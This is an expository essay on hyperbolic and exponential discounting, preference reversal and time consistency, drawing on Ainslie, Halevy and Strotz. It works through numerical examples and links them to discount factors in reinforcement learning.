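# Intertemporal conflict within one reward currency: hyperbolic discounting, preference reversal and learning agents

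## Rewards, delays and discount functions

Intertemporal conflict is disagreement between the choices that one agent makes, or would make, at different times. For example, a person plans on Monday to save Friday's pay, then spends it on Friday. The usual explanation is that two motives, such as prudence and appetite, prevail at different times. An agent with a single motive seems able to avoid this conflict if it values everything in one currency, because it can compare all its options on one scale and pick the highest.

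That reasoning leaves out delay. The agent has to compare rewards that arrive at different times, and most theories of choice give later rewards less weight. As time passes, the delays shrink and the weights change. If the ratio between the weights changes enough, the option that ranked first on Monday can rank second on Friday, even though the agent has learned nothing new and still cares only about reward. The psychologist George Ainslie built a theory of self-control on this possibility, and the same arithmetic applies to computer programs that learn from rewards.

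### Basic terms

An agent is anything that chooses, such as a pigeon, a person or a program. Reward is the single numerical quantity in which the agent values all its options, and economists usually call it utility. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error, the reward is a number that the program receives after each action.

A discount function d(t) gives the weight of a reward that arrives after a delay t. An immediate reward has weight 1, and the weight never rises as the delay grows. A reward of size r at delay t has a present value of d(t) × r, and a series of rewards is worth the sum of their present values.

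The weight might fall for several reasons. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, a review of the economic research, use "time discounting" for any reason to care less about a later outcome, including doubt that it will ever come, and "time preference" only for the wish to have a good thing sooner. Tannira and Bettencourt (2026), in *Why wait?*, add a reason unrelated to impatience or danger, which is that the unit used to measure the reward may change in value, as money does under inflation. The discount function does not show which of these reasons applies. Two agents with the same d(t) make the same choices between dated rewards, even if one is impatient and the other expects to die soon.

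In reinforcement learning, a policy specifies what the agent does in each state, meaning each situation it can tell apart from others. A value function gives the discounted reward the agent can expect from each state onward if it follows its policy.

### Three discount functions

Exponential discounting uses the weight

d(t) = γ^t

where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.8 a reward loses a fifth of its remaining value with every extra step of delay, and it makes no difference whether the step is the first or the hundredth. Economists more often quote a discount rate ρ, which works like an interest rate and relates to the discount factor by γ = 1/(1+ρ). A γ of 0.8 per day corresponds to a rate of 25% a day.

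Hyperbolic discounting uses

d(t) = 1/(1+kt)

where k sets how steep the curve is. With k = 1 per day the weights run 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The first day of delay halves the value of a reward, while later days cost much less. Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, put numbers on this: with k = 1 the fraction of value that survives one more step is 1/2 for the first step and 10/11 for the tenth.

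Quasi-hyperbolic or "beta-delta" discounting imitates that shape with simpler mathematics. The weight is 1 for an immediate reward and

d(t) = β × δ^t

for any delay of one step or more, with β and δ both below 1. Everything that is not immediate takes a single penalty β, and from then on δ does the work of γ. Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak introduced the formula in 1968 to study altruism between generations. According to Frederick and colleagues, Jon Elster first applied it to individual decisions in 1979, and David Laibson's work on saving in the 1990s set off a surge of interest among economists. Its attraction, as Benthall and Lujan (2026), in *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*, describe it, is that it approximates the hyperbola and stays easy to analyse.

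The agent may fix its weights once, on the day it makes a plan, or it may measure every delay from the present each time it chooses. A discount function used in the second way is called a sliding discount function. The example below assumes that all three formulas are used this way.

### Ten units, or fifteen a day later

Suppose an agent can choose between 10 units of reward on a certain day (the smaller-sooner option) and 15 units one day later (the larger-later option). The table gives the present value of each option, smaller-sooner first, for various delays until the earlier reward.

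| Discount function | Smaller reward is immediate | Smaller reward is one day away | Smaller reward is four days away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic, k = 1 | 10 against 7.5 | 5 against 5 | 2 against 2.5 |
| Exponential, γ = 0.6 | 10 against 9 | 6 against 5.4 | 1.30 against 1.17 |
| Exponential, γ = 0.8 | 10 against 12 | 8 against 9.6 | 4.10 against 4.92 |
| Beta-delta, β = 0.7, δ = 0.9 | 10 against 9.45 | 6.3 against 8.5 | 4.6 against 6.2 |

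Four days before the smaller reward is available, the hyperbolic agent values the larger reward more and plans to wait for it. Three days later it values the two equally, and once the smaller reward is available, the agent takes it. This is a preference reversal, a switch between two dated options as they draw nearer, without any new information about them. The sizes of the rewards, the delay between them and k all stayed the same. By its first-day valuation, the agent ends up with a reward worth 2 when it could have had one worth 2.5.

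The exponential agents never switch between rewards as the distance changes. With γ = 0.6 the agent always takes the smaller reward, and with γ = 0.8 it always waits for the larger one. The agent with γ = 0.6 is very impatient, but its preferences stay consistent, so impatience alone doesn't imply inconsistency.

Under a rule from Tannira and Bettencourt, an agent should wait as long as the reward grows faster than the discount rate. Waiting the extra day raises the reward from 10 to 15, a gain of 50%. An agent with γ = 0.8 discounts each day at 25%, so it always waits, while an agent with γ = 0.6 discounts each day at 67% and never does. The hyperbolic agent's daily rate falls with delay, from 100% on the first day to 50% on the second and 20% on the fifth. The 50% gain is therefore too small when the smaller reward is available immediately, but more than enough when both rewards are several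 days away. The beta-delta agent's rate drops from 59% on the first day to 11% on every later day, so its preference reverses abruptly when the smaller reward becomes immediately available.

In the exponential case, the distance to the rewards cancels out of the comparison, so the agent's choice depends only on whether γ is above or below 2/3. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019) note in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* that Robert Strotz proved in the 1950s that exponential discounting is the only sliding discount function that is consistent over time. In the hyperbolic case, the agent prefers the larger reward whenever the smaller one is more than 2 − 1/k days away. For k = 1, that means more than one day. For any k below 0.5, the condition holds even at zero distance, so the agent always waits. A hyperbolic agent therefore reverses its preference only on pairs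 of rewards where the gain from waiting falls between its high short-range discount rate and its low long-range one.

### Where the two curves come from

The exponential curve became the standard in economics through a five-page article that Paul Samuelson published in 1937. Earlier economists had explained waiting in psychological terms. In 1834, John Rae attributed thrift to self-restraint and the wish to leave an inheritance, and its absence to the uncertainty of life and the excitement of immediate pleasure. Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk added that people imagine their future wants poorly. According to Frederick and colleagues, Samuelson's model combined all of these motives into one parameter, the discount rate.

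Fievet (2021), in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*, argues that Samuelson's article was an attempt to measure utility and that the theory of discounting was a by-product. In Samuelson's thought experiment, a person receives a sum of money and spends it over a period, earning interest on whatever is left. An economist who knows the interest rate and the person's discount rate can infer from the pattern of spending how much satisfaction each further unit of income brings. To compare satisfaction at different dates, Samuelson assumed a constant discount rate "for simplicity". He called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximise a discounted sum of satisfaction.

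Economists adopted the formula almost at once anyway. Nobody had tested it against behaviour, and Frederick and colleagues attribute its adoption to its simplicity and its resemblance to compound interest. Tjalling Koopmans strengthened its position in 1960 by deriving it from a set of axioms, although he did not argue that the axioms were psychologically realistic either.

The hyperbola came from experiments with animals. Richard Herrnstein's matching law states that an animal with two continuing sources of reward divides its effort between them in proportion to the size and frequency of the rewards, and in inverse proportion to their delay. Applied to value, the law implies that a reward is worth its size divided by its delay, and in 1975 Ainslie proposed the weight 1/t. That formula makes every reward infinitely valuable at zero delay. Herrnstein in 1981 and James Mazur in 1987 suggested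 1/(1+kt), which starts at a weight of 1 and is now the usual form. George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec later published a more general curve with two parameters, which includes Mazur's as a special case and approaches the exponential as a limit.

### Why reinforcement learning uses γ

Reinforcement learning uses Samuelson's formula for different purposes than economics does. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, Rawat (2026) contrasts an "inference culture" in economics, where researchers try to recover people's preferences from data, with a "control culture" in engineering, where engineers typically take the objective as given and look for a way to compute a good policy for it. Economists therefore treat a discount factor as a fact about a person that research might uncover. Tannira and Bettencourt observe that in reinforcement learning it is mostly a hyperparameter, a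 setting that the designer picks before training for computational convenience.

Much of that convenience comes from recursion. The discounted reward from now on equals the next reward plus γ times the discounted reward from the next step on. In the example with γ = 0.8, the agent's best option is worth 12 at the moment of choice. A day earlier it is worth 0.8 × 12 = 9.6, and a day before that 0.8 × 9.6 = 7.68. The agent can calculate each state's value from that of the next state, without looking at the distant rewards again. Temporal-difference learning, which many reinforcement learning programs use, relies on this recursion. After each step, the program moves its estimate for the state it just left towards the reward it received plus γ times its estimate for the state it entered.

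This shortcut does not work with hyperbolic weights. Seen from today, rewards due tomorrow and the day after have weights of 1/2 and 1/3 (again with k = 1). Seen from tomorrow, their weights are 1 and 1/2. Converting tomorrow's weights into today's takes a factor of 1/2 for the first reward and 2/3 for the second, so an agent cannot calculate today's value from a single stored value for tomorrow. Fedus and colleagues report that researchers at first presumed hyperbolic discounting was incompatible with temporal-difference methods, a view the field has since revised.

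Exponential discounting also guarantees that learning can converge. The Bellman equation links the value of each state to the values of its successors, and a program can apply it repeatedly to improve a poor first guess. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard result that, if rewards stay within fixed limits and γ is below 1, each application is a contraction, meaning that it shrinks errors. If γ is 0.8 and the first guess is wrong by at most 10 units in any state, the largest error is at most 8 after one full update, 6.4 after two and about 1.1 after ten. Under hyperbolic discounting, the fraction of value that survives one more step approaches 1 as the delay grows. Moghimi and colleagues point out that this breaks the condition for contraction when the task has no end.

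Tasks without an end pose a more basic problem too. If a program can go on collecting reward for ever, its undiscounted total may be infinite under a good policy and equally infinite under a mediocre one, which leaves nothing to compare. With exponential weights, one unit of reward at every step for ever is worth

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ)

which is 2.5 for γ = 0.6, 5 for γ = 0.8 and 100 for γ = 0.99. Hyperbolic weights give no such figure. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit.

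Engineers call 1/(1−γ) the effective horizon and use it as a rule of thumb for how many steps the agent takes into account. Rewards lose value gradually, with no cutoff at the horizon, so with γ = 0.99 a reward 100 steps away keeps about 37% of its value. The rule is still useful for choosing γ. In *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control of Rotating Detonation Engine Mode* (2026), a study of engines driven by circulating detonation waves, one controller acted once every 10 units of simulated time and needed to look 100 units ahead, or ten steps, which gives γ = 0.9. According to the study, a longer horizon makes learning harder because more actions compete for the credit when a reward arrives. Moghimi and colleagues add that as γ approaches 1, the learning updates become much noisier and training can become unstable.

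Lowering γ to stabilize training may also change what the agent does. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates this with two simple left-or-right choices. In one, the agent goes left if γ is below 0.5 and right if it is above. In the other, the right-hand branch pays 0, then 50, then −50, for a total of 50γ − 50γ². An agent with γ near 0 barely counts the 50, and one with γ near 1 counts the later loss almost in full, so only agents with a middling γ go right. In the choice between 10 and 15 units, the switch comes at γ = 2/3.

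## Ainslie's account of conflict within a single currency of reward

An exponential agent with a daily discount factor of γ = 0.6 takes 10 units now over 15 units tomorrow, while one with γ = 0.8 waits for the 15. A single hyperbolic agent with k = 1 can make either choice, because it prefers the 10 units when they are available immediately and the 15 when both rewards are far enough away. Ainslie has argued since the 1970s that this reversal is enough to explain temptation and the effort people put into resisting it, without a second motive that opposes the pursuit of reward.

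Ainslie (1975) wrote in *Specious Reward* that economists were the first social scientists to notice people who sharply discount the future. He quoted Stanley Jevons's rule that future pleasures and pains should move us as strongly as present ones, apart from an allowance for uncertainty. *Picoeconomics* (1992), whose title is Ainslie's name for an economics of the motives inside one person, extended the argument to book length. *Breakdown of Will* (2001) restated it more simply and added newer research. Ainslie (2005) summarised that book in *Précis of Breakdown of Will*, which *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published with critical commentaries. In the summary, he opposes the conventional picture of a governing faculty, such as the ego, that discounts the future at a constant rate and so values its options consistently.

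### From one market to opposed interests

Ainslie (2017) argues that if a person can do one thing in place of another, the two must compete on some common basis, which he calls reward. He defines reward by its effect, as whatever makes the behaviour it follows more likely to recur. Most possible actions never compete directly, but a person can compare any option with any other through related choices. For example, few people ever choose between betting on a poker hand and voting for a candidate, but someone may have to choose between going to the card game and going to the polling station. Ainslie includes among these options the urge to get angry at another driver, the pull of a sore toe on attention and the search for a mathematical proof. He also cites brain-imaging studies in which separate sites compute different aspects of value, such as probability and emotional importance, and then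 feed into a single final path.

He then adds the hyperbolic discount curve. The 1975 article applied Herrnstein's matching law to a single choice between a smaller-sooner and a larger-later reward. Ainslie (2012), in *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict "Eyes Open" Self-Control*, lists four predictions of this curve. A hyperbola should fit choices between delayed rewards better than an exponential curve does. Preference should shift from the larger reward to the smaller one as both come closer. While the larger reward is still ahead, subjects should sometimes do things whose only function is to keep them from choosing the smaller one later. Finally, subjects who choose for a series of similar occasions at once should be more patient than those who choose one occasion at a time.

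All but the first of these depend on how the values of the two options change relative to each other. In the example with k = 1, the two value curves cross one day before the 10 units are due. If both rewards arrived at the same time, the curves would never cross, because the larger reward would always be worth more. Someone who slightly prefers tea to coffee, and can have either immediately, has no reason to protect that choice in advance. When the delays differ, they may have a reason, because each option can be the more valued one for a while.

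From this Ainslie concludes that, because reward selects behaviours, a routine that regularly secures the larger-later reward will persist, and so will one that regularly secures the smaller-sooner reward, as long as each prevails some of the time. Ainslie calls the processes sustained by a particular kind of reward an "interest", much as people speak of the farming interest in politics. In *Motivation must be momentary*, Ainslie (2006) describes the self as a population of these reward-seeking processes.

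The long-range interest gets its reward more often if it obstructs the short-range one before the curves cross, and the short-range interest does so if it gets around the obstruction. Scott-Kakures, in a review of *Breakdown of Will*, gives the example of a smoker who tells everyone about a plan to quit, so that a lapse would be humiliating, and later takes long solitary drives in the country to smoke. More foresight does not end the contest. According to Ainslie, processes that plan far ahead act long before their reward arrives, when its discounted value is low, so they can hold back the short-range ones only "by art rather than strength".

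These temporary preferences vary widely in how long they last. In Ainslie's scheme, as Scott-Kakures describes it, compulsions such as miserliness or overwork may last for years, while addictive preferences last for hours or days. Itches, pains and panic involve cycles so fast that the person may have no sense of taking part in them. Reward in this account is therefore distinct from pleasure. An experience can repeatedly attract attention, and so count as rewarding, even though the person finds it unpleasant.

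### What the rival explanations add

The oldest rival explanation sets reason against passion. Plato compared the soul to a chariot with one well-behaved horse and one unruly. In 1981 the economists Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin described a farsighted "planner" who has to rely on a shortsighted "doer". George Loewenstein later suggested that the doer's impatience comes from "visceral" states such as hunger and craving. Ainslie objects in *Breakdown of Will* that describing a battle between reason and appetite does not explain why one side wins on a particular occasion.

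Ainslie accepts that arousal contributes to some impulsive choices, but he thinks it explains too few cases. Procrastination involves no obvious appetite. People buy houses against their better judgement, or fail to pay into a pension, over periods much longer than any state of arousal could last. He also cites experiments in which subjects chose $50 after one year over $100 after three, yet often dropped that preference when both payments were delayed by another three years. Since the earlier payment was already a year away, the excitement of an immediate reward is unlikely to explain the original choice. In other cases the arousal may come after the change of mind, as when a person finds a loophole in a resolution and the craving becomes strong only afterwards.

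Other theories treat willpower as a separate source of strength, something like a muscle. Ainslie objects that this strength would have to come from outside the comparison of rewards that is supposed to determine choice. Some economists avoid the problem by letting the agent stop considering the tempting option shortly before choosing. Ainslie thinks this leaves out the case that most needs explaining, in which someone pays full attention to a temptation and still turns it down. His own explanation relies on the prediction that people will be more patient when they consider a whole series of choices together.

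Some theories place the two sides of the conflict in rival brain systems. Samuel McClure and colleagues reported in 2004 that brain areas humans share with other animals responded only to imminent rewards, while areas of the prefrontal cortex responded to rewards at all delays. Later versions describe a "hot" and a "cool" system, each discounting exponentially at its own rate. In a note added to the 2012 paper in 2018, Ainslie replies that a model with three adjustable parameters (two rates and the balance between them) can fit almost any data. He adds that if each system discounted exponentially, choices made in the hottest and in the coolest conditions should each show an exponential curve, but both show hyperbolic ones.

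The 2017 article treats several other explanations of impulsive choice in the same way. Ainslie says that many errors of reasoning disappear once people think a problem over, whereas temporary preferences, like optical illusions, persist even when people understand them. He doubts that addiction is a habit in the sense of mindless repetition, since addicts need flexible, goal-directed behaviour to get drugs in a hostile society. Some neuroscientists distinguish "wanting" a thing from "liking" it, and hold that wanting does not depend on reward. Ainslie asks how wanted options could then compete with all the others.

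He also argues that consistent discounting can't explain why people want self-control. People start life with steep discount curves and learn to act more patiently, so they must have some motive to change. An exponential agent has none, because however impatient it is, it expects to go on preferring what it prefers now. A hyperbolic agent can want to be more patient later, because it already favours patience when the rewards are distant.

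These arguments do not rule out the other mechanisms. Adding two exponential curves with different rates also produces preference reversals, so a reversal alone does not show that there is only one system. Ainslie (2021), in *Reply to commentaries to willpower with and without effort*, reports that apparently none of 26 commentators disputed hyperbolic discounting, though some thought his predictions could come just as well from treating delay as risk, or from hot and cold valuation systems. The main advantage of the single-market account is that it needs only one curve and one kind of motive, and still covers reversals in which nobody is aroused. Even if humans have other mechanisms too, an agent with one reward currency can work against itself, because one hyperbolic curve and one currency are sufficient for a reversal.

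### Disagreement between moments

A hyperbolic agent can have a complete, consistent ranking of its options on each date and still reverse that ranking over time. From four days away it prefers the larger reward, but it prefers the smaller one once that is available. The agent need not be pulled two ways at the same moment, which is what people usually mean by inner conflict.

A change of mind over time is easy to confuse with two different answers given on one day. In a demonstration from *Breakdown of Will*, Ainslie asks a roomful of people to choose between a cheque for $100 that they can cash now and one for $200 that they can cash in three years. More than half usually take the $100. When he delays both dates by six years, almost everyone picks the $200. People give both answers on the same afternoon, about different pairs of dates. The answers imply a later change of mind only if, in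 six years, people offered the $100 immediately would choose as they do today. If they had become more patient by then, they might keep to their plan to wait for the $200.

In *Is the evidence for hyperbolic discounting in humans just an experimental artefact?*, a commentary on the précis, the economists Harrison and Lau ask whether non-exponential preferences still imply inconsistency if preferences are not separable over time, meaning that the value of a reward on one date can depend on what the agent gets on other dates. Suppose a person likes variety and prefers fish to pasta on Friday, but only if Thursday's dinner was not fish. If they eat fish on Thursday and then choose pasta on Friday, they are following their original preference. To identify a genuine reversal, an observer has to specify the whole outcome, including what came before. Harrison and Lau also dispute the evidence that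 people discount hyperbolically at all, but the definition of a conflict does not depend on whether people do.

### Four agents that switch

Four examples help distinguish conflict from other changes of mind. In each, an agent first prefers 15 units on Friday to 10 on Thursday, but takes the 10 when Thursday comes.

Suppose that on Wednesday the agent learns that the person promising the 15 units has gone bankrupt. Its ranking changes, but it is not in conflict with itself, because on Sunday it would already have preferred the 10 units in the event of a bankruptcy. Ainslie's definition excludes this case, since he counts a switch as impulsive only "in the absence of any new information about its value". The exclusion can be hard to apply, because the passage of time sometimes provides information. A promise that has survived until Wednesday may be more reliable than it seemed on Sunday.

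Suppose the agent's tastes change. The 15 units stood for a concert, but by Thursday the agent no longer enjoys the music, so the concert would give it only 8. If the agent did not expect this change, it has learned something about the size of the reward. If it did expect the change and valued the concert by the enjoyment it would actually get, it already ranked the concert second on Sunday, so its preference never switched. Its Sunday and Thursday rankings still disagree if on Sunday it judges Friday's concert by Sunday's tastes, but then it is using a different scale on each day, and the conflict is no longer within one fixed currency of reward. The same reasoning applies to craving: if hunger makes a dessert more rewarding, and the agent allowed for this when it made its plan, becoming hungry gives it no reason to change the plan.

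The next agent is a simple program with neither memory nor foresight. It divides each reward by one plus its delay and picks the largest result. On Sunday it prefers Friday's 15 units to Thursday's 10, but on Thursday it takes the 10, although it has learned nothing new and the reward sizes haven't changed. It remembers no plan that it could regret breaking, and it never resists anything. Its two rankings of the same dated options are still incompatible, which can reduce the reward it collects.

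Suppose this program owns the right to Thursday's 10 units. On Sunday, four days ahead, it values that right at 2 and the right to Friday's 15 units at 2.5, so it will pay a trader up to 0.5 units on the spot to swap the first for the second. On Thursday it values the 10 units at 10 and the 15 units at 7.5, so it will pay up to 2.5 units to swap back. It ends up with the right it started with and is up to 3 units poorer, whether or not it detects the conflict. Ainslie describes hyperbolic discounters as money pumps because competitors who discount exponentially can buy a good from them when they undervalue it and sell it back when they want it more.

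The last agent discounts in the same way but correctly predicts what it will do on Thursday. On Sunday it expects to end up with an outcome it currently values at 2, when one worth 2.5 is available. It would therefore give up as much as 0.5 units to have the 10-unit option withdrawn, solely to stop its own later choice. An exponential agent would give up nothing, because with γ = 0.8 it expects to wait anyway, and with γ = 0.6 it expects to take the 10 units and already prefers to.

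The two hyperbolic cases give a weak and a strong form of self-conflict over time. Write V_t for the agent's valuation on date t, S for the smaller-sooner option and L for the larger-later one. An agent has self-conflict in the weak form if, for some earlier date s and later date t,

V_s(L) > V_s(S) but V_t(S) > V_t(L)

or the same with S and L exchanged. The options, their dates, the rewards they bring and the agent's information about them must stay the same, and the agent must not yet have received either reward. It is enough that the agent would rank the options this way if someone offered them. The strong form adds that the agent predicts on date s what it will choose on date t, and acts on that date to prevent or penalise the later choice.

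An agent might fall between the two, predicting its reversal perfectly but having no means of preventing it. The writer John Cheever, whose journals Scott-Kakures uses to illustrate Ainslie's theory, recorded year after year that he drank too much, described his disgust at it, and added that "each noon I reach for the whiskey bottle". He evidently foresaw the reversal, but these lines describe no attempt to stop it. On their own, they support the weak form with foresight but not the strong form.

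The opposite combination is also possible, because an animal might learn by trial and error to block a later option without representing the future. Scott-Kakures notes that pigeons show self-binding behaviour and that such tactics take little conceptual sophistication. Evidence that an animal acts in advance to remove an option it would otherwise take does not establish that it predicts its own choice. Ainslie thinks that conflict between short-range and long-range interests has probably never been important for animals outside a psychology laboratory.

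### Objections to calling it conflict

Scott-Kakures, drawing on the philosophy of akrasia, or weakness of will, objects that if the agent has a single ranking at every instant, there may be nothing left to call "conflict." The classic akratic judges that another action would be better *while* reaching for the bottle, whereas an impulsive person thinks "what the heck" and drinks. Hyperbolic discounting describes instability over time, so it seems to fit the impulsive person better. The philosopher Jeanne Peijnenburg, in another commentary on the précis, likewise distinguishes two forms of akrasia and calls the one that occurs over time broad or apparent.

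In Ainslie's view, the drinker's belief that abstaining would be better is part of the contest between interests, not a second ranking held at the same time. It works as a weak or "pale" personal rule, which the person adopted to strengthen a long-range plan and which has failed on this occasion. People present the rule to themselves as a belief about what is truly valuable because that makes it more stable. He also thinks that a drinker at noon most wants to drink now and abstain on all later days, so the drinker can sincerely prefer a sober life while drinking a glass of whiskey.

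Scott-Kakures finds the idea fascinating but replies that it explains the appearance of simultaneous conflict, which is not what many philosophers wanted to explain. That seems right, since Ainslie's account replaces the classic problem of akrasia with a different one. But self-conflict over time does not require contradictory rankings at one moment. Successive governments of a country can pursue incompatible policies even if each is united while in office.

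Scott-Kakures also wonders whether hyperbolic discounting explains akrasia or merely represents it. The worry would be serious if the only evidence for the curve were the reversals it is meant to explain. But researchers can estimate k from a subject's choices between other rewards at other delays, then predict where a reversal should occur. If the prediction is correct, the curve does more than redescribe the reversal, although it does not explain why evolution or learning produced that shape.

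Other critics, including several commentators in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, accept the reversals but question the interests. *The will* (2005) accepts that the force of a commitment depends partly on what present action predicts about future action, but argues that this is true without any analogy to bargaining between people. It finds the idea of competing interests or short-lived selves unconvincing. Sanabria and Killeen (2005) are more sympathetic. They compare interests to the homunculi, or little agents inside the person, in the theories of Sigmund Freud and B. F. Skinner, and credit Ainslie with building them from simple algorithms, but they say he leaves the rules of competition and cooperation "underspecified". *Problems with internalization* (2005) adds that the theory becomes harder to test as it internalizes concepts whose meaning lies in overt behaviour and its consequences.

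In his response, *A bazaar of opinions mostly fit within picoeconomics* (2005), Ainslie argues that his framework can accommodate every mechanism of self-control the commentators specified. This only partly answers them, because a framework that accommodates every proposed mechanism may not exclude much. In the same response, he concedes that the will has no animal model and no consistent behavioural correlates. In the 2012 paper, he also accepts that his theory gives up the ability to predict a unique choice from a person's prior incentives, which economists value. Once present choices depend on predictions about future ones, the same incentives can support more than one outcome.

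The word "interest" can still be useful for describing people. The smoker who drives into the country has learned a routine that serves one reward and evades measures taken in favour of another, and the routine may persist between episodes. But neither definition of self-conflict refers to interests. The program with no memory satisfies the weak form with one formula and no competing parts, and the agent that pays to have an option withdrawn satisfies the strong form with the same formula and an accurate forecast. The objection therefore counts against Ainslie's theory of how the self is organised, but not against the claim that the rankings conflict.

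In *Three other motivational factors*, the philosopher Bach (2005) challenges the claim that reward alone determines choice. According to Bach, Ainslie assumes that an option's force at a given time is directly proportional to its discounted reward as the person assesses it then, and so overlooks three other factors that can change that force independently of perceived reward. The objection matters particularly for judgement, because we ordinarily think that a person can conclude that an action is right, and act on that conclusion, without first finding it the most rewarding option.

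Ainslie replies to this kind of worry by treating judgement as part of the market. Intelligent people do calculate future values, but their calculations affect behaviour only if they create some motivation in the present. He compares the planning part of the mind to a playwright, who has a design for the whole evening but must also hold the audience's attention from one moment to the next. He also describes a bet that pays people ten years' income for holding their breath until they pass out, and costs them half a year's income if they fail. Holding out would do them no harm, and the calculation favours trying. Many people would still doubt that they could do it, because the urge to breathe would become overwhelming before the prize arrived.

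The example shows that judgement can fail to control action, but not that judgement has no force of its own when it succeeds. Ainslie defines reward broadly, as whatever makes behaviour more likely to recur, so any motive a critic proposes counts as reward once it has that effect. This makes the claim that reward governs all choice almost impossible to refute, and the claim then explains little about how judgement works. The claim about the discount curve is easier to test, because an experimenter can fix two rewards and their dates, vary only how far in advance the subject chooses, and see whether the choice changes.

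## Time consistency and why exponential discounting is special

People's answers in Ainslie's cheque demonstration imply a later change of mind only if the same people would still take an immediate $100 six years later. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, points out that most research on the subject has assumed this kind of stability. This stability is one of three separate conditions on an agent's choices between dated rewards.

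### Three conditions on dated choices

Suppose an agent chooses three times between 10 units of reward and 15 units a day later. On Sunday, it chooses between 10 units that day and 15 on Monday. Also on Sunday, it chooses between 10 units on Thursday and 15 on Friday. On Thursday, it chooses again between 10 units that day and 15 on Friday.

The agent's preferences are stationary if its two Sunday answers match, so that adding the same delay to both options makes no difference. They are time invariant if it gives the same answer on Sunday and Thursday to the question about an immediate 10 units. They are time consistent if its Sunday plan for Thursday matches what it chooses on Thursday.

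To state these conditions in general, write (x, t) for a reward x on date t and consider three statements:

- A: on date s, the agent prefers (x, t) to (y, u).
- B: on date s, the agent prefers (x, t + h) to (y, u + h).
- C: on date s + h, the agent prefers (x, t + h) to (y, u + h).

Stationarity means that A is true exactly when B is. Time invariance means that A is true exactly when C is, and time consistency means that B is true exactly when C is. Each equivalence must hold for all rewards, all dates that have not yet passed and every shift h.

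The table gives the answers of four agents to the three questions.

| Agent | Sunday: 10 on Sunday or 15 on Monday | Sunday: 10 on Thursday or 15 on Friday | Thursday: 10 on Thursday or 15 on Friday | What holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, γ = 0.8 | 15 | 15 | 15 | All three |
| Hyperbolic, k = 1, delays counted from the present | 10 | 15 | 10 | Time invariance only |
| Exponential, γ = 0.8 on Sunday and 0.6 on Thursday | 15 | 15 | 10 | Stationarity only |
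| Hyperbolic, k = 1, delays always counted from Sunday | 10 | 15 | 15 | Time consistency only |

The second agent is the familiar hyperbolic one. It applies the same formula every day, but its plan for Thursday fails when Thursday arrives.

The third agent discounts exponentially on each date, so adding the same delay to every option never changes its choice that day. But its discount factor falls during the week, and on Thursday it no longer wants to wait. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* (2023) studies agents of this kind, and gives the example of a young person who can see from their elders that they will discount differently in middle age.

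The last agent gives Sunday a weight of 1, Monday 1/2, and so on down to 1/5 for Thursday and 1/6 for Friday, and it never revises these weights. On both Sunday and Thursday, it values the Thursday reward at 2 and the Friday reward at 2.5, so it waits for Friday as planned. Its weights have the same shape as the second agent's did on Sunday. The agents differ only in that the second restarts the curve every day.

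Halevy proved that any two of the three conditions imply the third, so no agent can break exactly one of them. If A is equivalent to B, and A is equivalent to C, then B must be equivalent to C, and that last equivalence is time consistency. The other two cases work the same way.

An experimenter who asks only the two Sunday questions tests stationarity. To infer from the answers that people will abandon their plans, the experimenter must also assume time invariance, which Halevy found implicit in most of the literature. This assumption can matter in practice. When Halevy asked students all three kinds of question, about half of those whose choices were inconsistent over time had stationary preferences, like the agent whose γ fell during the week.

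### Does a rational agent need stationary preferences?

Many people feel that an ideally rational agent should keep to its plans unless it learns something new. The philosopher Schwarz, in *Time consistency and stationarity*, is not fully convinced of that but grants it for the sake of argument. He sees no appeal in stationarity. Suppose you like a glass of wine now and then but not every day. You had none yesterday, you will have none tomorrow, and you know that you will have some in nine days. You may reasonably prefer to have wine today and to skip it in ten days. These preferences violate stationarity, but they don't conflict with your later ones, because on day ten you will still prefer to skip the wine.

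Halevy's result seems to make this impossible. If your basic preferences do not change, time invariance appears to hold, and together with time consistency it implies stationarity. Schwarz replies that time invariance can fail even when your basic preferences stay the same, because the condition ignores what came before and after each option. For example, you might prefer "wine now" to "no wine now" today, but prefer the opposite on day ten because you had wine the day before.

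Halevy states in a footnote that he places no separability restrictions on preferences. Schwarz thinks this is false, since comparing one isolated dated reward with another already assumes that the reward's value does not depend on what the agent gets at other times. The objection does not affect the proof, which only links equivalent statements. The dispute is over what a failure of time invariance shows. In the wine case, it shows that the drinker's circumstances differ, while what the drinker cares about stays the same.

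The problem largely disappears if the size of each reward already reflects the circumstances. *General Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) describes a diner who gets a reward of 1 from pizza, or 0.7 if they also had pizza the night before, and 0.8 from Chinese food, or 0.5 if they also had Chinese the night before. After a pizza, this diner does best to order Chinese. The rewards account for the taste for variety, and the discount function can be anything. Stationarity then restricts only the discount function, requiring that adding the same delay to two rewards of given sizes does not change the choice between them.

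Schwarz's doubt still applies to that narrower condition, because nothing said so far shows that rationality itself requires it. An agent has to satisfy the condition if it wants consistent plans and also applies the same discount function afresh on every date. The agent that counts all its delays from Sunday doesn't satisfy it, yet its plans never conflict.

### Strotz's theorem

In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1955) separated two reasons for giving a future date a special weight. He might care how much he enjoys champagne next September 26 because of how far away it is, or because it is his birthday. The distance shrinks as the day approaches, but the day remains his birthday. Strotz therefore let the calendar date affect the size of the reward and made the discount function depend only on the distance from the present. This gives a sliding discount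 function, which starts again from the present each time the agent chooses.

He then asked which of these functions would lead a person to stick to a plan every time they reconsider it. Only the exponential function would. A simplified derivation for an agent that acts once a day takes a few lines.

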